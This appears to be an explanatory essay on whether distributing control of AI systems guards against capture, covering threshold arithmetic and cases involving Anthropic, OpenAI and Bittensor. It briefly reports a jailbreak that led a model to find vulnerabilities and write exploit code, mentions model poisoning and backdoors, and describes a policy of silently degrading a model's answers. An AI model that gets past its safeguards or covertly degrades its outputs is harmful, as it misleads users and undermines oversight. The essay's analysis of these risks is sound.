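# Does distributing control of an AI system protect it from capture?

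## What it means to distribute control, and how to calculate the protection

Control of a system is distributed when several parties each hold part of the power to change, run or stop it. Constitutions distribute control by dividing authority between a legislature, an executive and courts. Banks do it by requiring two officers to each turn a key before a vault opens. Since Bitcoin appeared in 2009, programmers have done it with blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly so that no single computer can change earlier entries. As artificial intelligence has grown more powerful, and the ability to build it has become concentrated in a few companies, many people have proposed distributing control of AI too, arguing that an AI system is safer from takeover or corruption if no single company, state or person controls it.

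Capture means gaining effective control of a system against the purposes or rules it exists to serve. People capture systems by theft, purchase, pressure or deception. For example, a thief with an administrator's password can do it, as can an investor who buys enough votes to empty a treasury or an employee who secretly changes what a model learns. A foolish decision that an owner makes within the rules is not capture, and neither is a disk failure. Accidents will still matter below, because the precautions that keep thieves out can also lock the owners out.

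Whether distributing control of an AI system protects it from capture is partly a question of political philosophy, but much of it is a matter of counting how many parties an attacker must win over and estimating how hard each would be to win over.

### What there is to control

An AI system has several parts that someone could seize. A learning algorithm builds the model from training data, such as text, images and records, and the model continues to receive updates afterwards. Anyone who can insert material into the training data or the updates can poison the model, which means corrupting it with harmful examples. Poisoning may leave a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and remove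 its safeguards. Ordinary software around the weights determines which requests reach the model, what tools it can use and what gets logged. All of this runs on hardware, and the owner of a data center can cut the power regardless of what anyone else has agreed.

Other kinds of control are decisions, such as when to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives the far-reaching example of an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system with it. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the choice was its to make.

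In July 2026 Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill in the US Congress to require a kill switch for AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. MINT Research (2026) noted that the bill involves the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. All three answer to one president, so anyone who controls the president may not need to win them over separately, even though control appears to be distributed.

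Distributing one of these things does not necessarily distribute the others. In *AI centralization and the one ring* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt imagines a single project that trains the world's most powerful models and licenses many companies to adapt and sell them. Customers would see many sellers, but the project would still control all of them through the licenses.

### Votes, keys, contributions and copies

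"Decentralized" may mean that a system distributes votes, keys, contributions or copies, and an attacker has to do something different in each case.

Control can be distributed by giving people votes, each a share in a collective decision. A clear modern example is the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members control its funds and rules through votes recorded on a blockchain. Voting power usually comes from governance tokens, which are digital assets that can be bought and sold. An attacker needs a majority of the votes cast, which may come from far fewer than half of the members. Where votes are for sale, the price of that majority measures how safe the system is.

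A key is a secret number that authorizes an instruction. In a multisig, a digital account or control that needs signatures from a set number of keyholders, each holder has a complete key of their own. Cryptographers can also divide one key into shares. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, explain the trick with RSA, a widely used signature method. An RSA signature on a message m is m raised to the power of a secret number d (keeping only the remainder after division by a large public number). A trusted party, the dealer, splits d into three random-looking shares that add up to d in the appropriate arithmetic. Each holder raises m to the power of their own share, and someone multiplies the results:

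m^d₁ × m^d₂ × m^d₃ = m^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = m^d

The product is a valid signature, yet nobody put the key back together to make it, and a thief with two of the shares still cannot work out d. The dealer, of course, has seen all of d. If the dealer kept a copy, the three holders protect nothing. (Schemes exist in which the holders generate the key jointly and no dealer is necessary.)

Contributions are the pieces that many parties supply to a common product: code for an open-source program, examples for a training set, or updates in federated learning, where many devices or organizations train one model together while each keeps its own data. Contributors seldom need one another's consent, so unless someone checks the contributions, an attacker needs to control only one contributor.

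Copies are complete working versions of a system held by different parties. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it, and if the system is captured, its users can fork it, which means continuing with a copy under different control. Copies also protect against loss, but they give no say over the original, and a secret kept in nine copies can leak from any of them.

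Blockchains have a reputation for distributed control partly because people confuse these meanings. Thousands of computers may hold copies of a ledger while a few people decide what the software does. *In Code We Trust* (Gazi, 2025) argues that the governance of major blockchain networks is significantly centralized, despite their founding commitment to open participation.

### The argument for distribution, and the reply

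Advocates have two adversaries in mind, one of which is an outside attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out the engineer's case in a 2017 essay, which the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) republished as *What does decentralization really mean*. He argues that a centralized system has sensitive points that an attacker can hit for much less than the whole system is worth, so removing them makes an attack more expensive. Buterin adds that a system with many separate components is less likely to fail by accident, and that its participants find it harder to collude against everyone else.

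The other adversary is whoever holds central control. *AI centralization and the one ring* argues that power corrupts because most people behave decently in part out of dependence on others of roughly equal power, and great power frees its holder from that pressure. An organization on its way to such power will also attract people who want it for themselves. Good character at the start is therefore a poor guarantee, or in Konwinski's words, "good intentions are not a governance system." *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by a researcher in AI safety, argues that no party, including a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence, because a model's personality cannot replace a democratic process. James Madison wrote in *Federalist 51* that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," and the essay credits the survival of the United States to such checks and balances rather than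 to the virtue of its presidents.

Konwinski also argues that medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could find and point out mistakes, and that frontier AI loses this correction when it is closed to most researchers. This supports letting many people inspect a system, but it does not obviously support letting many people change it.

These writers all think distributing control has drawbacks. Cotton-Barratt calls the post deliberately one-sided and concedes that several competing projects may find it harder to maintain high safety standards. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several stakeholders to help prevent anyone from seizing power, but warns that wide distribution has its own risks. A single careful owner can act quickly and keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them, so some plans for AI governance would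 bring Western development into one project, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes.

The main objection is that decentralization works only within rules that limit it. Alex Chalmers argues this in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, aimed at activists who want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. Chalmers asks which communities these are and who draws their boundaries. Participatory meetings tend to attract activists, academics and professionals rather than a representative group, and the proposals contain no mechanism to stop an organized minority from capturing the process. Somebody must also pay for the computers, set the technical standards and settle disputes between communities, and voluntary agreement doesn't provide for any of this.

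Chalmers would divide control of AI among many bodies rather than centralize it. The essay's model comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villages and fishing communities manage shared resources, in some cases for centuries. The arrangements that lasted had overlapping ways to monitor and enforce rules, so one could fail without bringing down the others, and many of them placed local bodies inside larger ones. In eastern Spain, for example, associations of irrigators share out the water of each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia resolves disputes between them. Chalmers wants medical boards, insurers and other professional bodies to govern the use of AI in their own fields, with states handling matters such as the security of model weights. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that Ostrom's villagers wanted to preserve what they shared, whereas a profession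 threatened by AI may declare it unsafe in order to protect jobs. The objection is fair, and it applies to any scheme that gives groups a veto. Chalmers also admits that adding such bodies, however many, would not change who builds the most powerful models.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Madison was defending a constitution made almost entirely of bounding rules, and Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs." The camps still disagree about whether particular rules hold when somebody attacks them. To settle that, we need to know how many parties the attacker must defeat.

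### Thresholds

A threshold rule, written t-of-n, lets any t of n parties act together and prevents any smaller group from acting. To issue an instruction, an attacker must win over t parties. To block others from issuing one, an attacker must win over n − t + 1 parties, which leaves fewer than t willing to act. Under a 5-of-9 rule, either attack takes five parties. Blocking takes four parties under a 2-of-5 rule and one under a 3-of-3 rule, where any single holdout can stop the system from acting.

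Suppose that an attacker has the same probability p of compromising each party, and that success against one makes success against another neither more nor less likely. The chance of compromising exactly i of the n parties is then

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parties out of n. The middle factor is the chance that those i parties fall, and the last is the chance that all the others hold. Capture happens when t or more fall, so its probability is the sum of this expression for every i from t to n. Statisticians call it the tail of a binomial distribution.

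The table uses p = 10%. Its last column gives the chance that the system locks up because too few parties can still act, if each party independently has a 10% chance of losing its key. All these probabilities are illustrative. Nobody has measured how likely a given keyholder is to fall for a given trick, and real keyholders differ.

| Rule | Parties needed to act | Parties needed to block | Chance of capture | Chance of lock-up |
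|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 1-of-9 | 1 | 9 | 61% | one in a billion |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27% |

Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of capturing any one party. With nine parties and a threshold of five, the attacker must capture at least five of them. Although there are 126 ways to pick five parties, the attacker's chance of success is only about one in 1,100, more than a hundred times lower than with a single party. Advocates of distribution have this result in mind, and it is correct under these assumptions.

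The number of parties is by itself a poor measure of protection. Under the 2-of-5 rule, an attacker needs only two of the five keyholders and has ten pairs to choose from. The chance of capture is 8.1%, so having five keyholders instead of one gives the owner almost no extra protection against theft.

If an attacker needs to capture only one of nine parties, the system is much less secure than with a single owner. All nine must resist, which happens 39% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself nine times), so the attacker wins the other 61%. A program that accepts unchecked changes from any of nine maintainers has this structure, and so does a secret model with complete copies in nine laboratories. Distribution nearly always enlarges what security engineers call the attack surface, all the points at which an attacker could enter a system. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space* (Bodó, Brekke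 and Hoepman, 2021) cites earlier work by Troncoso and colleagues for the point that decentralization, done naively, may multiply the lines of attack.

A high enough threshold can make up for having more parties to attack, even if each party is weaker. If each of the nine has a 30% chance of being compromised instead of 10%, a 5-of-9 rule yields a 9.9% chance of capture, about the same as one party at 10%. Brandão and colleagues note that in cryptography, a threshold scheme may improve security even though its components are individually weaker, but with a low threshold it may be easier to break than the single key it replaced.

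High thresholds make it more likely that lost keys will lock the system, as the last row of the table shows. Requiring all three keys cuts the chance of capture to one in a thousand, but losing any one of them locks the system, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With a single owner, the chance is 10%. The 5-of-9 rule protects slightly better than 3-of-3 against theft and makes a lockout about 300 times less likely, but it requires finding nine suitable people.

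The best threshold therefore depends on the action. A high threshold is sensible for instructions that would do harm if an attacker gave them, such as retraining a model or moving its weights. For an emergency stop, the worse failure may be that nobody can trigger it, so a 1-of-9 rule could be reasonable. But that rule also lets any one of the nine, or anyone who captures one of them, switch the system off.

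The numbers change again when the parties must first agree on what to do, as the computers that maintain a blockchain must. If faulty parties can do nothing worse than stop responding, a majority of working parties is enough under suitable assumptions about timing. If faulty parties can send false messages, and different ones to different parties, Brandão and colleagues report that more than two thirds of the parties must be honest in many common settings. In those settings, an attacker can stall the group by corrupting a third of it.

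### When the parties are not independent

Everything so far assumes that the parties are independent, meaning that compromising each one would take a separate effort. There are often fewer independent parties than keys or votes.

A common-cause failure is one event that compromises several parties at once, such as a flaw in software that they all use. Give such an event a 2% chance of compromising all nine holders. If it happens, the attacker wins outright; in the other 98% of cases the earlier calculation applies. The chance of capture becomes

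0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00089 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%. A risk that looked small beside the 10% chance of losing any one key has multiplied the total by more than twenty, and it now accounts for over 95% of it. A single owner exposed to the same event would face 11.8%, so the nine holders are still better off, but by a factor of less than six where the simple sum promised more than a hundred. Recruiting more people does not help. A 51-of-101 rule would leave the chance of capture at 2%, because the shared flaw does not care how many keys there are.

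Engineers have long known that distributing a system protects it less when its parts can fail for the same reason. Buterin compares the chance that one computer fails with the chance that five out of ten fail together, then warns that the comparison breaks down when failures have a common cause. Brandão and colleagues point out that once an attacker discovers a vulnerability that every component shares, exploiting it everywhere may take almost no extra effort. They list operating systems, hardware designs, network protocols, physical locations and even passwords as things that supposedly separate components may share. The remedy is to use components that differ in these respects, but this is expensive, and at some levels there are only a few alternatives.

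Shared ownership can undo the independence of key holders, just as shared software can. If one company holds four of the nine keys under a 5-of-9 rule, and whoever compromises the company gets all four, the attacker then needs only one of the five remaining holders. The chance of capture rises from 0.09% to 4.1%, about 46 times as much, although the rule still requires five keys. If the company held a fifth key, it could act alone.

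In an open system, one person can pretend to be many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If anyone can join under a new name for free, an attacker can create as many parties as the threshold requires, and n and t no longer measure the protection. Designers respond by making each identity expensive or by having an authority check who joins, but that authority then becomes worth capturing. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, accordingly defines decentralization as the spread of power over a large, representative base of independent people. Many networks that call themselves decentralized would struggle to meet that definition.

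The protection from having independent holders also weakens over time. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance each year of stealing any given key, and the holders never replace their keys. After five years, the thief has a 41% chance of having stolen any given key and about a 29% chance of having stolen at least five of the nine. After seven years, the chance of having stolen at least five is 55%, slightly worse than the 52% for a single key, because a majority rule helps only while each key is more likely than not to be safe. If the holders replaced all nine keys every year, making stolen ones useless, the risk over five years would be about 0.4%. Threshold schemes can replace the holders' shares without changing the public key that everyone else relies on, provided that the thief never holds too many shares at once.

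### Four questions for a real system

To apply the arithmetic to an actual system, one has to know what is distributed (votes, keys, contributions or copies) and over which part of the system. One also has to know how many parties are enough to act, how many are enough to block, and whether those parties are independent. Checking independence means finding out who employs the keyholders, who appointed them and what software they use.

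The formula leaves out whether anyone can see a bad decision and stop it in time. The binomial sum treats capture as complete once the attacker controls t parties, but many systems allow a decision to be stopped after that point. A timelock, a compulsory delay between the approval of a decision and its execution, gives the honest parties a day or a week to notice what has happened. If they catch and cancel half of all hostile decisions in that time, they halve the risk. This holds even if one event has compromised every keyholder at once, as long as somebody outside the captured group has the power to cancel. The delay doesn't protect against actions that bypass it, such as the theft of a model's weights, which no later vote or signature can undo.

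## Control held by one company: Anthropic and OpenAI under pressure

Each of the strongest AI models on the market is controlled by a single company. That company trains the model, keeps the weights on its own or rented computers and gives customers access over the internet, so it can change or withdraw the product for everyone at once. This is a 1-of-1 rule, and distributing control is worthwhile only if it protects better against capture.

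Governments, investors, cloud providers and employees may each be able to force a company to act against its wishes. Anthropic and OpenAI both came under such pressure between 2023 and 2026, and neither case involved theft or hacking.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters to block dangerous requests. On Friday the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time.

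The order left American citizens free to use the models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Users lost Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In less than five hours, Anthropic had withdrawn a model that it said was available to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

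The pressure began with Amazon, which owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells its models to cloud customers. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, as did at least five other companies. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter followed that afternoon. Anthropic, which had resisted persuasion, complied with the legal order that evening.

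People disagree about whether the jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Both may be right, since a company can be complacent about a minor flaw. Either way, the executive branch did not have to convince anyone outside it before the models went offline.

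On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the result as a fragile truce, with a continuing risk that the government could switch off the company's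 models at will.

Buying from two American companies reduces that risk less than buying from two independent parties would, because Washington can put pressure on both. In the same month, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The European Union had gained access to Mythos earlier in June, after weeks of talks, and lost it on June 12. *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported that the EU said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Open weights also protect against withdrawal, since a company cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's machine.

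### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In fall 2025 the department asked the company to remove all its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

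On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

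The Pentagon had effective control of the copies of Claude it had already received. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found, on evidence that the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and cannot see what the military types into it. The model doesn't update itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. These findings contradicted the memorandum behind the designation, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation. The two restrictions were promises in a contract that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, though it could refuse to sign the next contract or to supply a newer model.

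On paper, the designation procedure looks like distributed control. The statute requires the secretary to consult other officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, and notify Congress. The department's own regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. In practice, two officials signed a joint recommendation and a third, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote the four-page supporting memorandum. All three worked for Hegseth, and Michael's memorandum is dated three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

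Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

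On September 25, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system, and the majority held that the word does not require a hostile motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that this reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce terms that the department finds unreasonable. This account of the opinions comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case.

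In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

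### Is a government order a form of capture?

One answer is no. Every company must obey the law, so the rules its systems run under already include obeying lawful orders. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026) applies this argument to the military in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a vital technology leaves commanders unsure whether they can rely on it. Hegseth went further, accusing Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. On this view, the company attempted a capture and the government stopped it. Anthropic accepts part of the argument. It has said that military decisions belong to the department, and that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through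 a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

The other answer is that officials can use legal powers to get what the law does not entitle them to. Pressure is an ordinary means of capture, and Judge Lin found that the government had applied it unlawfully. Anthropic had told the department that dropping its two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." If a government can make a company give up such limits by threatening its business, the limits last only as long as officials tolerate them. The June order raised a similar worry. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had skipped a legally required consultation and public notice, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume.

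The second answer is right about some orders, depending partly on what they demand. A government that stops buying a product has not captured it. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out before Lin's ruling that a government needs no extraordinary power to end contracts, decline to renew them or exclude a supplier through the usual procedures. Ordering a model withdrawn from the public is a stronger measure, but it also only blocks use of the model. Forcing a company to supply a model for uses it has refused would give the government effective control of the technology against the company's purpose. Hegseth threatened to do this under the Defense Production Act but did not.

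The other part of the difference is whether anyone outside the government's chain of command can overturn the order. In the Pentagon case a judge did so, but six months after Hegseth's announcement, and another court then upheld the parallel designation. Fable was offline for 18 days before the government itself relented. Anyone who depends on a model has to plan for such delays, however the courts eventually rule. In practice, then, the government of a company's home country can block alone, and it may be able to make the company act.

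### OpenAI's board and the veto that failed

OpenAI had tried to solve a different problem, pressure from investors. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it needed more money than donors would give, it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's legal control. The directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive if he strayed from it.

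On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used this power to remove the other two, chief executive Sam Altman and board chair Greg Brockman, from the board. They also dismissed Altman as chief executive, and Brockman then resigned from the company. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details. Nobody seriously disputed their authority to act. Five days later, Altman was set to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

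The board could replace OpenAI's chief executive but controlled little else that the company needed to operate. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers for training and running its models. Within three days of the dismissal, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory and made clear that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to do so unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. The other three directors still held a majority of the seats and could have refused to resign, but OpenAI would then have had almost no staff and would still have depended on Microsoft.

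The seven hundred OpenAI employees who signed the threat to leave were far from independent of one another. Many were sincerely angry at a board that would not explain itself, but they also had interests in common. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made the threat safer for all of them. The investors were not independent of the employees either, because they also stood to lose from Altman's departure.

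It is harder to say whether the reversal was a capture. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. So the staff may have saved the company from a poor decision. Still, OpenAI had given the board its veto so that it could overrule people with money at stake. The veto gave no protection against those people, because employees and investors forced the board to back down in less than a week.

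OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the sole right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Those directors agreed to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation's board gained explicit power to halt a model's release. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing power, so OpenAI could spread its dependence over more suppliers.

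These changes improved the formal veto. The attorneys general also gave it the backing of outsiders with legal power who do not work for OpenAI or own its shares, which it had lacked in 2023. But almost the same people sat on the foundation's board and the corporation's, so the boards were not two independent checks. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two foundation directors would not sit on the corporation's board. The restructuring also did nothing to stop employees from leaving together if the foundation dismissed a popular chief executive, because the attorneys general could defend the foundation's right to dismiss the executive but could not force employees to stay.

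### The case for central control

The pressures on Anthropic and OpenAI worked because each company could act quickly and completely on its own. Defenders of central control see the same ability as its main advantage. Someone must be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from every user in one evening. It then repaired the model's safeguards and released the new version to everyone at once. If users had been running their own copies, those who most wanted to use the flaw would have been the least likely to install the repair.

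A single controller can also delay or limit a model's release. Bove reported that Anthropic showed Mythos to a selected group of users earlier in 2026 and released Fable to the general public only later. In the month before Fable's launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners; it considers the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws uniquely attractive to attackers. Anthropic could make these decisions without persuading a rival, winning a token vote or recalling copies from strangers.

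The number of laboratories needed to release a model matters for honest mistakes as well as for theft, which supports the argument for central control. If nine laboratories hold complete copies of a dangerous model, only one has to misjudge it as safe and release it, and nobody can take the release back. Requiring five of the nine to approve a release would be safer than having a single owner, if their errors were independent. But a central authority or some technical means would have to enforce that rule by ensuring that no laboratory held a complete copy it could release alone. The case for central control is therefore much stronger against schemes that hand out copies than against those that require several approvals.

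How much a company achieves by withholding a model also depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is. If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable removed little of the ability that had alarmed the government, because other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public but could not stop a competitor from releasing a similar model, and Axios reported at the end of June that China was moving closer to producing a rival. A withheld model's weights also remain on the company's servers, where a thief or a disloyal employee might still reach them, so some proposals would require two people to approve any access to weights inside a company.

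Finally, the argument assumes that the controller wants to use its power well and remains free to do so. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos 5 from the general public, but the government forced it to withdraw Fable against its own judgment. Its control over access worked equally well in both cases. It would work just as well for an executive who wanted to cut off a critic or a rival, and with a single controller, no second party could prevent this by refusing.

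## Bittensor: a decentralized AI network run by three keys

Bittensor is one of the best-known attempts to build AI without a single company in control. The network pays strangers in its own digital currency, TAO, for AI work. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, and the currency had a market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone can join and compete for the payments, but in 2026 the power to change the network's rules lay with three keys.

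### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI task, such as generating text or images. In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026) counted 128 subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. (Maymin co-owns a project that runs on Bittensor.) Miners do the subnet's task, and validators score their output. Every 12 seconds the network creates half a TAO and divides it among the subnets. At March prices, the TAO created each day was worth about $1.2 million. Within each subnet, 41% of the reward went to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner, who defines the task and the scoring rules. Since October 2026, owners have been able to choose a different split within limits, according to Bittensor's *Releases*.

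A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that its owner and supporters have locked up behind it. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the network takes the stake-weighted median of the scores for each miner and trims scores too far from it. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The weighted median is 0.2 because the validator with 60% of the stake gave that score, so the network cuts the other two scores to 0.2. Validators also earn more when they agree with the consensus, which gives the smaller two a reason to score closer to the largest validator next time.

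Weighting by stake prevents anyone from gaining influence through false identities, since somebody who splits 10% of the stake among a thousand wallets still has 10% of the weight. But whoever holds most of the stake in a subnet decides which miners get paid.

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. A redesign that month replaced their vote with a market. Each subnet now has its own token, called alpha, and a pool in which anyone can swap alpha for TAO. The price of alpha is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the amount of alpha, and trades keep the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 alpha, the price is 0.1 TAO. Selling 1,000 alpha into the pool leaves 11,000 alpha and about 909 TAO, so the price drops by 17%. From November 2025 the network paid subnets according to how much TAO was flowing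 into their pools, and in July 2026 it went back to paying them by price. Under either rule, a large holder who sells a subnet's token also reduces the subnet's income.

### Covenant-72B

The most impressive product of this system so far is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. A company called Covenant AI organized the training on its subnet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the model as the largest trained until then by pooling computers over the internet, and the first of that scale whose training was open to unvetted contributors.

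Each contributor, or peer, began a round with the same weights θ, trained for 20 minutes on an assigned portion of text, and ended up with slightly different weights. The old weights minus the new ones are the peer's update, Δ. Peers compressed their updates more than 146 times and uploaded them. Everyone then downloaded the R updates selected for that round and calculated the same new model:

θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

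The step size α was 1 for most of the run. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds a round, so the computers spent 94.5% of their time training. The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B. Meta trained LLaMA in a data center on nearly twice as much text, and it did better on five of the seven tests. LLaMA dates from 2023, and the best models of 2026 are much better than both.

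At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round, and the average per round was 16.9. Lidin and colleagues counted network IDs and treat 70 as a minimum because IDs can change hands. But if some operators held several IDs, there could have been fewer than 70 independent parties. Joining also required expensive hardware. Each peer needed at least eight B200s, which Nvidia makes for data centers, although *The Bittensor Schism*, from the Bittensor community news site TAO Daily, describes contributors with commodity graphics processors.

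A validator tested how much the peers' updates improved the model's predictions on small samples of text and chose which ones to include. It penalized peers whose updates helped more with random text than with their assigned text, since this suggested copying. The system also rescaled the updates so that an unusually large one could not dominate the average. All updates went through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare. An attacker could join as a peer and try to slip harmful updates past the validator, or capture the validator and choose the updates directly.

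### Who can change the rules

A subnet's owner controls the rules inside the subnet, but the network's software determines the owner's powers and pay. Changes to that software go through sudo, the network's master administrative authority. In July 2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance*, a multisig of three Opentensor Foundation keys held sudo, and there was no voting on the blockchain. The largest validators had once formed a senate, but developers had since removed it from the software. The three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, are developers whom the foundation appointed early in the network's history, according to Bittensor's developer documentation from April.

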